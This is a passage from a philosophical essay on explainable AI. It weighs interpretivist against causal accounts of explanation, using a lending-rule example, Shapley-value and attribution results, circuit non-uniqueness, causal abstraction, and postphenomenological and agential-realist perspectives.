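Translation may not go beyond reporting facts. The researcher who links the principal component to the word "money" has discovered something and could have been wrong. The link is also probably causal, since putting the word in an email changes the number. Someone who favours causal explanation can say that the researcher has described a longer stretch of mechanism, which begins outside the computer.

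This response works less well for concepts that include a judgement. Suppose the bank's debt flag turns on when an applicant's repayments exceed 40% of their income. The threshold is a fact about the mechanism, but calling the debt "high" adds the judgement, which comes from lending practice, that 40% is a lot. In an example Zednik uses for another purpose, a loan system forms its own internal categories, which roughly match character traits, and places a person who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in the category "foolhardy". An engineer could test whether that category raises the risk score. But the label "easily deceived" might fit many of the same people, and it could give a loan officer a different opinion of them.

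### How much the argument proves

Whether explanations always contain interpretation depends on what "interpretation" means. The philosopher Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, whom Renftle and colleagues cite, define it as something a person does to an explanation to make it more understandable. In that sense, explanations don't always contain interpretation, because an explanation has to exist before anyone can interpret it. Interpretivists must therefore mean something else. They might mean that context determines which causal facts an explanation includes, that context also supplies concepts those facts lack, or that explanations exist only in the observer's mind.

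The argument shows that context determines which causal facts belong in an explanation, but causal theorists can accept this. The philosopher David Lewis, whose account of causal explanation Miller quotes, held that to explain an event is to provide "some information about its causal history". The word "some" leaves room for selection. Lewis could agree that the applicant's income answers one question and their debt another, and still hold that both answers report causes.

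An explanation can depend on context without being subjective. Nyrup and Robinson compare "good explanation" with "tall". A height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once people have settled on a standard, they can check whether someone meets it with a tape measure. Similarly, once the applicant has named the neighbour as the foil, running the model on both applications will show which flag made the difference.

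Nyrup and Robinson's framework has an awkward consequence. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and relatives who believe in astrology ask why. If the only purpose of the explanation is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true, then an account of the positions of the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that truth almost always matters as well, and that giving families only a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. A stricter philosopher would say that the relatives had been comforted but given no explanation. The selection argument does not depend on Nyrup and Robinson being right about this, since it applies just as well if every explanation has to be true.

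Interpretivists who claim that context supplies concepts which the causal facts lack must also show that no wider set of causal facts would determine the right concept. This further claim looks false for the concept "contains the word 'money'". The case of risk is mixed. Zednik says that an employee must know that an output of 0.794 indicates a relatively high risk. The bank could check the number against past repayments, but whether the risk is too high depends on how much the bank is willing to lose. The claim is most plausible for concepts such as caution and exclusion, which classify the refusal as a kind of social act. Defenders of causal explanation can reply that calling the refusal cautious or exclusionary evaluates it without explaining it. Miller's evidence does not help here, because he sets aside non-causal explanations, such as explaining what someone meant by a remark.

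### Explanations that exist only in the mind

The claim that explanations exist only in the mind is the one that Mattioli and colleagues attribute to the interpretivist group of XAI methods. They describe the explanations in this group as neither causal nor driven by data. Interpretivism is one of four groups, which they call paradigms:

| Paradigm | What developers assume about explanations | Examples |
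|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | They exist, and people can know them fully by examining the model | Gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input |
| Contemporary realist | They exist outside the mind, but people reach them only from some standpoint | LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM |
| Interpretivist | They exist only in the human mind | LRP, HINT, concept bottlenecks |
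| Postmodern | They exist only as relations, for instance between one input and another | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |

Several of these methods produce similar-looking saliency maps by passing information backwards through the network. Grad-CAM counts as realist because its developers tested whether its maps located the right objects in pictures. Integrated Gradients counts as postmodern because it explains an image only by comparing it with a reference input, which may be all zeros. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that a small technical change can bring in very different assumptions, and warn researchers against choosing a method whose assumptions conflict with those of their field. On this view, a medical scientist who believes in a reality outside the mind should be wary of an interpretivist method.

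The warning is useful, but the sorting gives little support to the claim about the mind. Mattioli and colleagues classify a method mainly by how its developers justified it, which may not match what it computes. For example, Zednik describes LRP as starting from the network's output and working back one layer at a time, using the units' activity and the weights between them to calculate how responsible each unit is. Two people could disagree about whether the resulting picture looks right, but the calculation would give them the same numbers. LRP's developers may have relied too much on appearances when they tested it, but that does not make the explanation something in a person's mind.

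Concept bottlenecks are an even less convincing example. In these models, developers choose a set of human concepts in advance, and the network estimates those concepts as an intermediate step towards its output. Because the estimates help cause the output, this example supports the moderate claim that context supplies the concepts more than it supports the claim that explanations are purely mental.

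The postmodern group has a similar problem. Its explanations are relative because they compare an input with a reference point, but a relative explanation can still state a fact about the model, as the answer to the applicant's question about the neighbour does. Mattioli and colleagues place counterfactual explanations among the realist methods, on the grounds that these still explain the original input, although they too compare it with an alternative. Mattioli and colleagues also class DeepLIFT as postmodern on its own but as realist when it is part of SHAP, where the reference inputs come from the training data. They acknowledge that people may later justify a method differently from its developers. If so, the groups describe people's assumptions, and developers who assume that explanations are mental could be wrong.

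To get from the original argument to the claim about the mind, an interpretivist would have to add that anything that depends on people's questions or concepts exists only in their minds. There is little reason to believe this. A debt depends on human concepts and practices, but the applicant cannot clear it by thinking about it differently. Zednik accepts that many different explanations of a system can be equally legitimate, and holds that the elements they cite are all equally "real".

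Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) suggest that explanations emerge from the interplay of the model, its human interpreters, the datasets, the XAI tools and the social setting, rather than being extracted ready-made from the model. On this view the observer is only one contributor, so replacing LIME with another tool could change the explanation even if the observer's beliefs and expectations stayed the same.

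## Do the technical methods settle on one explanation?

When LIME and another tool give different explanations, one or both may be wrong, or they may measure different things. It is hard to tell which with a large network, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare the results with. The two-flag lending rule avoids this difficulty because it has no hidden parts.

### One refusal, several sets of numbers

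Let *x*₁ be 1 if an applicant has a low income and 0 if not, and let *x*₂ do the same for high debt. The rule is then

refusal = *x*₁ · *x*₂

which equals 1 only when both flags are present. The refused applicant is the case (1, 1), and the task is to say how much each flag contributed.

A common answer uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the people who ran it up. SHAP applies them to models, with features in place of people. The idea is to add the applicant's features one at a time, credit each with the change in output it brings, and average the results over every possible order. With *n* features in total, feature *i* receives

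φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · ( *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) )

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The lending rule can't run with a flag missing, so someone has to decide what "absent" means. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes one option, called Baseline Shapley, which replaces the missing flag with its value in a reference case, the baseline.

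Suppose the baseline is an applicant with neither flag, (0, 0). If the income flag is added first, the case becomes (1, 0) and the output stays at 0. Adding debt then raises the output to 1, so debt gets all the credit. If debt is added first, income gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each flag 0.5. If the baseline is instead the same applicant last year, with the same low income but no debt, (1, 0), then income is the same in both cases and adding it changes nothing in either order. Income gets 0 and debt gets 1.

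Other methods give further answers. If the flags could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient at (1, 1), which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each flag, would be 1 for both. The result of LIME's linear fit depends on how much weight it gives to the more distant altered copies.

| Method applied to the same refusal | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline with neither flag | 0.5 | 0.5 |
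| Shapley values, baseline with low income only | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Linear fit, all four possible cases count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit, the case with neither flag hardly counts | about 1 | about 1 |

There are also two minimal counterfactual explanations, because removing either flag alone reverses the refusal.

Each of these answers is correct, but for a different question. That fits the view that explanations depend on what someone has asked, but it does not rule out causal facts, since all the numbers follow from the same four outputs of the rule. The numbers can mislead when someone passes them on without the question. For example, an applicant who sees "income 0, debt 1" may conclude that income played no part.

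Users of Shapley values often defend them by citing a mathematical result that they are the only method satisfying certain reasonable conditions, or axioms. One axiom is that a feature the model ignores must get zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that this result applies only after someone has chosen *v*, and that the choices in use give very different results. In one version, *v*(*S*) is the model's average output over the training cases that match the applicant on the features in *S*. This can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. If everyone from a certain postcode had both flags, knowing the postcode alone would make refusal certain, so the postcode would get some credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect in a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features.

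In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) showed that the most important feature, and even the sign of a feature's contribution, can also depend on whether the analyst explains a model's probability, the log odds, or the final decision to accept or reject. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, which they ask researchers to publish with their results.

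### Disagreement among practitioners' tools

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of how often these tools conflict. It began with interviews of 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME's weights and Shapley values measure different things. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

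Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six methods, four datasets and eight models. Agreement was worst on text. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the top 11 words from each pair of methods, and in most cases fewer than a tenth of the words were in the same position on both lists. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is almost no relationship.

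In a second study, 25 people from academia and industry saw pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. About a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuitions. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people often choose an explanation because it fits their expectations, which should worry interpretivists too.

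Later researchers tried to reduce the disagreement or locate its source. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, so that developers could choose how much agreement they wanted. This produces a different model whose explanations agree, but it does not show which explanation of the original model was right. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the conflicts to how a method fills in absent features and how it treats features that act jointly, then looks for regions of the data where these choices make no difference. The lending rule has conflicts of both kinds because its two flags have an effect only in combination.

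### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

Many people use attributions to decide what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some of the most popular methods can be useless for this purpose. The theorem covers complete methods, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Suppose a model calculates a risk score from debt alone, and an applicant scores 0.7 when the baseline average is 0.4. Completeness fixes the attribution to debt at 0.3, whether the score is rising, falling or flat near the applicant's own level of debt. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether paying off a little debt would help.

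Models with many features require a second condition, linearity. If a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method explains each feature by its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case. Bilodeau and colleagues considered someone who uses only the attribution to judge between two ways the model might behave near a given case. In the worst case,

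specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would do equally well. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the case and then bends the model far away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution takes any desired value. The theorem therefore needs a flexible class of models and inputs with more than a few possible values, so it does not apply to the two-flag rule.

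A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attribution methods usually work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell in which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

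The proposed remedy is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one worked case with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. So there was a fact about what the applicant should change, and an experiment could find it. The attribution failed because it explained the difference from an average instead.

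Researchers have since found that correlated features cause similar problems for much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed. For the lending rule, a group score could attribute the whole refusal to low income and high debt together, which is closer to how most people would describe the rule.

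*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) when features carry nearly the same information. Suppose income and rent nearly always rise together, and one model relies on income while another, equally accurate, relies on rent. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, but stability requires the same ranking for both. A ranking that allows ties can avoid the contradiction, but it gives less information. This conflict is between models, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) warns against confusing it with conflict between methods applied to one model. If two models reach the same predictions in different ways, their explanations ought to differ.

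### Many circuits in one small network

A defender of causal explanation can attribute most of the disagreement so far to differences in the question or the model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) kept both fixed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether only one explanation meets the standards of mechanistic interpretability. They call this property identifiability, after the statistical term for parameters that data can determine uniquely.

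They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that runs from its inputs to its output. They then tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

- **Circuit first.** Find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what its neurons compute. There were 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and on average 535.8 consistent ways to read each one as a set of logic gates.
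- **Algorithm first.** Propose an algorithm, then look for places in the network that respond to interventions as its steps would. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they described different steps or put the same steps in different places. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

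Duplicate pathways are one reason a network can have several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a network that has two pathways, each sufficient on its own. In a lending version, units A and B each become active when an applicant has both flags, and the network refuses the loan if either unit is active. Either unit alone reproduces every decision, so preferring the smallest circuit does not help to choose between them. But if a researcher switches on either unit alone for an applicant with neither flag, the network refuses the loan, so the correct circuit must contain both. More interventions settle the matter here, but they do not always. The algorithm-first strategy used interventions on the XOR network and still produced 159 matches.

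Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable, which suggests that some of the variety is superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three families of language models and found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Researchers are therefore more likely to find a unique explanation for some behaviours than for others.

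The explanation also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components look much the same for unrelated tasks, whereas circuits made of single neurons vary from one input to another within the same task. Researchers can also describe a single circuit at several levels, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a circuit can therefore have more than one faithful interpretation. These descriptions need not conflict. For example, "it checks for high debt" and "it compares repayments with 40% of income" can both be true of a bank's model, if that comparison is how it checks for high debt.

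These results support interpretivists less than they might seem to. They show that several mechanistic explanations can pass the usual tests, but not that meanings or social practices should decide between them. Knowing about lending, or about what a refusal means to an applicant, would not help anyone choose among 85 circuits for XOR.

### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more direct question about what the researcher contributes. It concerns causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Roughly, the network does so if there is a translation between the algorithm's steps and the network's internal activity, such that changing a step affects the output in the same way as changing the matching activity. Researchers score a translation by how often the algorithm and the network give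 the same output after such changes.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, every algorithm matches every network that performs the task. They also assumed, among other things, that each layer of the network preserves all the information in the input and can lead to any output.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not perform the task. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to the other person, and the model has to fill in "Juana". They took untrained Pythia models, whose weights were random, and used a second neural network as the translation. The algorithm matched these models perfectly. An untrained model has not learned to track who gave what to whom, so the algorithm must have come from the translation.

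Here the explanation clearly comes from the interpreter, but the same experiments show two ways to detect this. The translation failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not been trained on. When they allowed only linear translations, which cannot bend or fold the network's activity, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

Restricting researchers to linear translations assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues could give no principled rule for how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction may do little harm. But most researchers had searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss such cases.

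### When agreement earns trust

Scientists often trust a result because several independent methods lead to it. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply this reasoning to XAI. Their starting point is that there is no correct answer to check explanations against, and they propose two requirements.

Explanation method robustness requires a single method to give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for clearly different ones. Explanatory robustness requires several methods with the same goal to agree about the same case, and not to agree across different cases. Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish explanation method robustness before they look for explanatory robustness, because several unreliable methods may agree by accident.

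Each requirement also demands that different things get different explanations, which is less obvious but important. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which most saliency maps looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random weights. Such maps may be stable, but they can't show what the network learned. The flexible translations in Sutter and colleagues' experiments fail in the same way, because they map trained and untrained models to the same algorithm.

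The same-goal condition avoids treating every disagreement between explanations as a fault. Shapley values with two different baselines disagree about the refused applicant, but they make different comparisons, so their disagreement is no reason to distrust either. The methods also need to be independent for their agreement to add much evidence. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give each flag 0.5 when the baseline is (0, 0), but this agreement adds little evidence because both methods have to divide the same total and the rule treats the flags alike. Removing each flag and running the model again would be a better check.

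Schuster and Boge describe their study as purely conceptual and accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. They have evidence that failing the requirements counts against an explanation, but experiments are still needed to show how strongly meeting them correlates with being correct. Those experiments would require models whose correct explanation is already known.

### Which disagreements could disappear?

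More computation can remove disagreement that comes from sampling. LIME may give different weights on two runs if it samples too few altered copies of the input. Sampling cannot account for much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, since they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than usual.

More data can help when features tend to occur together. If almost everyone in a bank's records with a low income also has high debt, a model that relies on income may be as accurate as one that relies on debt. Records of people with only one of the two would show which models are wrong. To test what a single finished model relies on, the bank doesn't need new records, because it can make up applications with only low income or only high debt and see what the model does.

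Better methods can remove disagreement that comes from weak tests. For example, switching on single units does this for the network with two pathways. Better methods can also make results more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and it develops guarantees of stability against such changes. No one knows whether stronger tests would leave only one explanation of a large network. Méloux and colleagues compare the possibility that several might remain to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

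Some disagreements are about what an explanation has to get right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separates these from disputes about measurement. Two researchers who agree on what faithfulness means but estimate it differently can validate their estimates against each other. But one may call an explanation faithful only if the model's computation runs through the features it cites, while the other requires only that removing those features lowers the model's score. In the network with two pathways, an explanation that cites only unit A would pass the first test and could fail the second, because B would still produce the refusal. The researchers could not decide which standard to adopt by measuring more accurately.

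Similarly, when the bank chooses a baseline, it cannot learn from data about the lending model which comparison the applicant is asking about or which one it has a duty to provide.

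## What have philosophers of technology and anthropologists added?

Choosing a baseline for the lending model is a little like choosing the scale for an instrument. Someone has to choose it before there is a result to read, and readers need to know what was chosen. Long before XAI existed, philosophers of technology studied how people learn about the world through instruments, and anthropologists studied how to work out what people's actions mean. Writers in both fields now apply this work to machine learning.

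### Reading the world through an instrument

The American philosopher Don Ihde distinguished several ways in which a technology can come between a person and the world. People look through a pair of glasses and hardly notice them, which Ihde called an embodiment relation. In a hermeneutic relation, people look at the instrument and read the world from it. Someone indoors who sees that the thermometer outside shows −10°C knows that it is cold without feeling cold, but only if they know what the numbers mean. Ihde wrote the two relations as

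(I – technology) → world

I → (technology – world)

In the first, the person experiences the world through the technology, while in the second they attend to the technology itself, which represents the world.

A loan officer who reads a risk score has a hermeneutic relation to the applicant. XAI adds a second instrument. With LIME, for example, the officer reads weights to understand the model, which is itself an instrument for reading applicants. To interpret the weights, the officer has to know that a positive weight counts towards refusal and which altered cases LIME used. The officer can misread either the score or the weights.

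XAI is an attempt to understand the relation that Ihde's notation marks with a dash between "technology" and "world". Physicists can say how a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. But Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, acknowledges that people cannot fully trace how a deep learning system transforms what it presents to them.

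*The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) builds on Ihde's work on scientific imaging. Ihde thought that scientists increasingly need interpretation because they study so much through instruments that construct images. Demichelis's example is the famous picture of a black hole, which scientists assembled from eight radio telescopes' data. Nobody can check the picture by looking at the black hole unaided.

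Demichelis thinks AI has taken this further in two ways. Chatbots have to interpret instructions in ordinary language, and people have to interpret what AI systems produce. Demichelis prefers the word "interpretability" to "explainability" for XAI techniques, arguing that they only estimate how much each variable counted and do not provide the unambiguous explanations that mathematics requires. In Demichelis's view, machines interpret but do not understand, because they cannot feel the moment when something makes sense. By contrast, Mykhailov summarises a 2024 paper by Soraj Hongladarom and Auriane van der Vaeren that treats large language models as agents that can both interpret and understand text.

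The argument about "interpretability" does not justify its step from estimation to interpretation. A pollster also makes estimates, but reporting a margin of error is not interpreting the voters as a historian interprets a revolution. Some XAI results are not even estimates, such as the Shapley values for the two-flag rule or the output of the lending model with the debt flag switched off.

Demichelis is more convincing about history. Demichelis quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who observed that even when algorithms produce nonsense, it tends to follow the structure of historical prejudices. A person can recognise that pattern only if they know some of the history, and a list of weights doesn't contain it.

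### Has postphenomenology left out culture?

Ihde founded a school called postphenomenology. Phenomenologists study how things appear to people in experience, and postphenomenologists study how particular technologies change that experience. Romele (2024), in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, argues that the school took up only one of Ihde's two programmes. The first dealt with the relations between a person, a technology and the world, and the second with how a technology's use varies between cultures. For example, Australian explorers left sardine cans in the New Guinea highlands in the 1930s, and New Guineans turned them into elaborate headdresses for special occasions.

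Romele argues that neglecting the second programme has led the school to wrong answers, not just incomplete ones. Romele calls postphenomenology a failed project and compares it to a lintel supported by a single pillar. Romele also accuses it of "materialist idealism", meaning that it attends to material devices but sets aside the symbols, habits and social arrangements that shape how people use them.

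Romele's main case comes from fieldwork at a centre for artificial legs. Romele found that body and device never fused there, contrary to what postphenomenologists had written about "cyborg relations". A soft liner and sometimes extra socks separate the leg from the socket, sweat collects in the gaps, and wearers have to clean or change the liner at least three times a day. In Romele's view, ideas about humans merging with machines, which both patients and staff held, bridged the gap between body and device.

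If this is right, watching a loan officer read a chart of feature weights will not fully show why the officer trusts it. The officer may trust it because of newspaper coverage of AI, or because the bank rewards quick decisions. Romele has studied such ideas about AI. A study of eight newspapers from four European countries found that institutions used the phrase "AI ethics" to discuss norms, academics used it to criticize, and businesses treated AI ethics as a problem to solve with technology.

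But showing that patients and staff held certain ideas is easier than showing that those ideas bridged the gap between leg and device. To show that the ideas had this effect, Romele would need to compare these patients and staff with people who wear the same devices but do not share the ideas. It is also unclear how much context an explanation should include. Almost anything about a society could affect how people read a chart, and Romele accepts that covering it all would take many researchers.

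Romele argues that objects limit how people can interpret them, so some readings are better than others. To illustrate this, Romele cites the Italian writer Umberto Eco, who once told the philosopher Richard Rorty that a screwdriver can open a package as well as turn a screw, but that nobody should clean their ears with one. The same limits apply to XAI tools, such as the saliency maps that barely differed between trained and random networks.

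### Black-box AI in the clinic

In *Rethinking explainability*, Friedrich, Mason and Malone (2022) apply postphenomenology to medicine. They describe a stalemate between critics who think doctors cannot responsibly use AI that nobody can explain and supporters who dismiss explainability and emphasise the benefits. They argue that both sides overlook how the technology affects relations between doctor and patient. They conclude that explainability concerns doctors more than patients, that its absence brings no new kind of concern into the doctor-patient encounter, and that the use of black-box AI need not depend on explainability.

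The conclusion about patients is plausible in an ordinary case. Suppose a doctor recommends a biopsy after a scan. The patient usually can't follow how the scanner makes its image or how the radiologist reads it, and trusts the doctor to vouch for both. If a neural network reads the scan instead, the patient's position is much the same. The doctor's position changes more, because she could have asked the radiologist to point to the suspicious shadow and say what was wrong with it.

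This only works as long as the doctor can still vouch for the reading. If she cannot judge whether the network is credible, the patient loses something too, even if he never wanted an explanation. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) warns that recommendations nobody can trace might alter the relationship between physicians and patients, with far-reaching consequences for some decisions. It suggests that how much insight doctors need depends on the kind of decision. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, want developers to design medical AI so that practitioners can understand how it arrives at its recommendations and engage with them critically, which they hold also benefits patients. Explainability may therefore matter to patients mainly because it matters to their doctors. That fits the first conclusion of Friedrich and colleagues but makes it harder to accept that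 there is nothing new in the encounter between doctor and patient.

*Co-designing diagnosis* (Kudina and de Boer, 2021) describes the doctor's work more fully. Kudina and de Boer follow Drew Leder, who used Gadamer's ideas to describe diagnosis as reading several "texts" together: what the patient feels, the story the patient tells, the findings of the examination, and the graphs and numbers from instruments. A doctor cannot begin a diagnosis without expectations about what might be wrong. Kudina and de Boer call these expectations bias and argue that they are necessary and productive.

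Expectations can also make people miss what they are looking at. Kudina and de Boer describe an experiment in which researchers asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, without telling them that some of the images contained a picture of a gorilla. 83% of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that most who missed it had looked straight at it.

A machine-learning system has its own biases, which come from its data and its designers. When IBM launched Watson for Oncology, a system to assist cancer doctors, the system's data reflected American prescribing habits that differed from practice in places such as Taiwan. Kudina and de Boer think nobody can remove every such bias. They recommend that doctors treat a system's suggestions as contributions to a discussion with patients and colleagues, not as instructions to act on immediately.

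This defence of bias treats two different things as one. A radiologist's expectation about where nodules usually appear is a useful starting point, but a model that performs poorly for younger black women because its data came mostly from white men is just making mistakes. Gadamer's reader can revise a bad presupposition, whereas a trained model's weights normally don't change in response to the conversation. The doctor has to notice the problem instead, which is difficult without some explanation of what the model responds to. Kudina and de Boer report that clinicians already find it hard to contradict an algorithm.

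### Barad's agential realism

Ihde's arrows connect a person, a technology and a world that are already separate. Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher, rejects that starting point. In Barad's theory of agential realism, the observer, the instrument and the object have no definite boundaries until a particular practice draws them. Barad calls such a practice an "intra-action", because "interaction" would suggest that the things already existed separately. Barad calls the boundary that the practice draws an "agential cut".

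Barad's model is an experiment in which light passes through two narrow slits and forms bright and dark bands on a screen, as overlapping waves would. Physicists later repeated the experiment with single particles and found that the bands disappear if someone tries to measure which slit each particle goes through. Niels Bohr concluded that neither a wave description nor a particle description is enough on its own, and that what physicists observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad extended this conclusion from quantum physics to knowledge in general.

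Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji bring the theory to XAI in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They call an explanation "immanent" if it supposedly already exists inside the model and only has to be found. They use three optical metaphors, which draw on Barad and on later work by Østerlund and colleagues, to show what people assume when they use a method. The metaphors are ways of looking at methods, not strict classes.

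| Metaphor | What people assume about the tool | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Refraction, as through a lens | It shows what is in the model without altering it | Saliency maps, LRP |
| Reflection, as in a mirror | It gives a partial or distorted image of something already there | SHAP, LIME |
| Diffraction, as with the two slits | It takes part in producing what people find | Interactive debugging, contrastive explanations |

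Morreale and colleagues also put the metaphors into symbols. Under refraction and reflection, a tool produces a representation of the model, and then a person interprets it. Under diffraction, each act of explaining is a configuration

δ*ᵢ* = D(*M*, *Aᵢ*, *Hᵢ*, *Cᵢ*)

where *M* is the model, *A* the apparatus, *H* the human and *C* the context. A person compares several of these configurations to arrive at an explanation and is changed by doing so. The formula lists the ingredients but does not define D, so nobody can use it to calculate what will happen when one of them changes.

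Their simplest example is a heatmap, whose coloured pixels explain nothing until someone says, for instance, that the network focuses on this region because it has learned to associate it with cats. The pixels and the sentence are both part of the explanation, and the sentence does not come from the network.

Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make a language model's computation readable by replacing parts of it with simpler components called features, then grouping related features under a label. They labelled one group "Michael Jordan". Morreale and colleagues point out that some features in the group respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Michael Jordan. They take this as a sign that researchers are imposing their own concepts on what is already an approximation of the model.

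The example shows that people supplied the label, but a defender of causal explanation could use it just as well. To show that the label fits badly, someone had to measure what the features respond to, and the measurement counted against what the researchers expected. The mismatch would be hard to understand if the features' responses depended in any deep way on the interpreter's concepts.

Morreale and colleagues also draw on the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who argues that human and machine abstractions have no common standard of comparison. Examining a model's inner workings might therefore reveal nothing that people could translate into their own terms. This may be true of some parts of a network, but in other cases people have identified what a model relies on and confirmed it by experiment, as with the bank's debt flag.

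### An interface for making music

To show how their view might affect design, Morreale and colleagues describe an imaginary interface for a system that generates music from written prompts. The interface would display several explanations side by side, along with the tools, data and people that produced each one.

In one scenario, a developer wants to know what the system has learned about "sacred" music. The developer asks for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then changes "sacred" to "religious", or removes a certain region's tracks from the training catalogue. Several users describe how the sacred quality changes between versions. Comparing their notes might reveal that organs and choirs appear only when the catalogue includes songs from that region, and therefore that the catalogue perpetuates a colonial idea of sacred music.

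In another scenario, a lawyer looks for the training song that contributed most to a new piece, generating the music repeatedly with different attribution methods and different parts of the catalogue and recording every run. In a third, a musician looks for passages where the system's analytical tools disagree. One tool labels a string part as melody, another as accompaniment and another as background texture. The interface would highlight the conflict, which might lead the musician to redefine these terms or invent new ones.

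The musician's case suits the theory best, because people who know a piece well can disagree about whether a string part is melody or accompaniment. The other two cases rely on experiments that a causal theorist would recognise. If the developer removes a region's music, whether the organ disappears does not depend on the listener, although whether the result sounds sacred might. The lawyer probably needs an answer that opposing counsel could reproduce.

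Morreale and colleagues say that their framework is mainly conceptual and that they have not tested the interface. They also argue that if explaining a model involves choosing what to include and leave out, the people who choose are responsible for the result. For example, a bank that explains a refusal by comparing it with one baseline rather than another cannot excuse itself by saying that the tool produced the numbers. This ethical argument does not require the whole theory.

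### What could count against agential realism?

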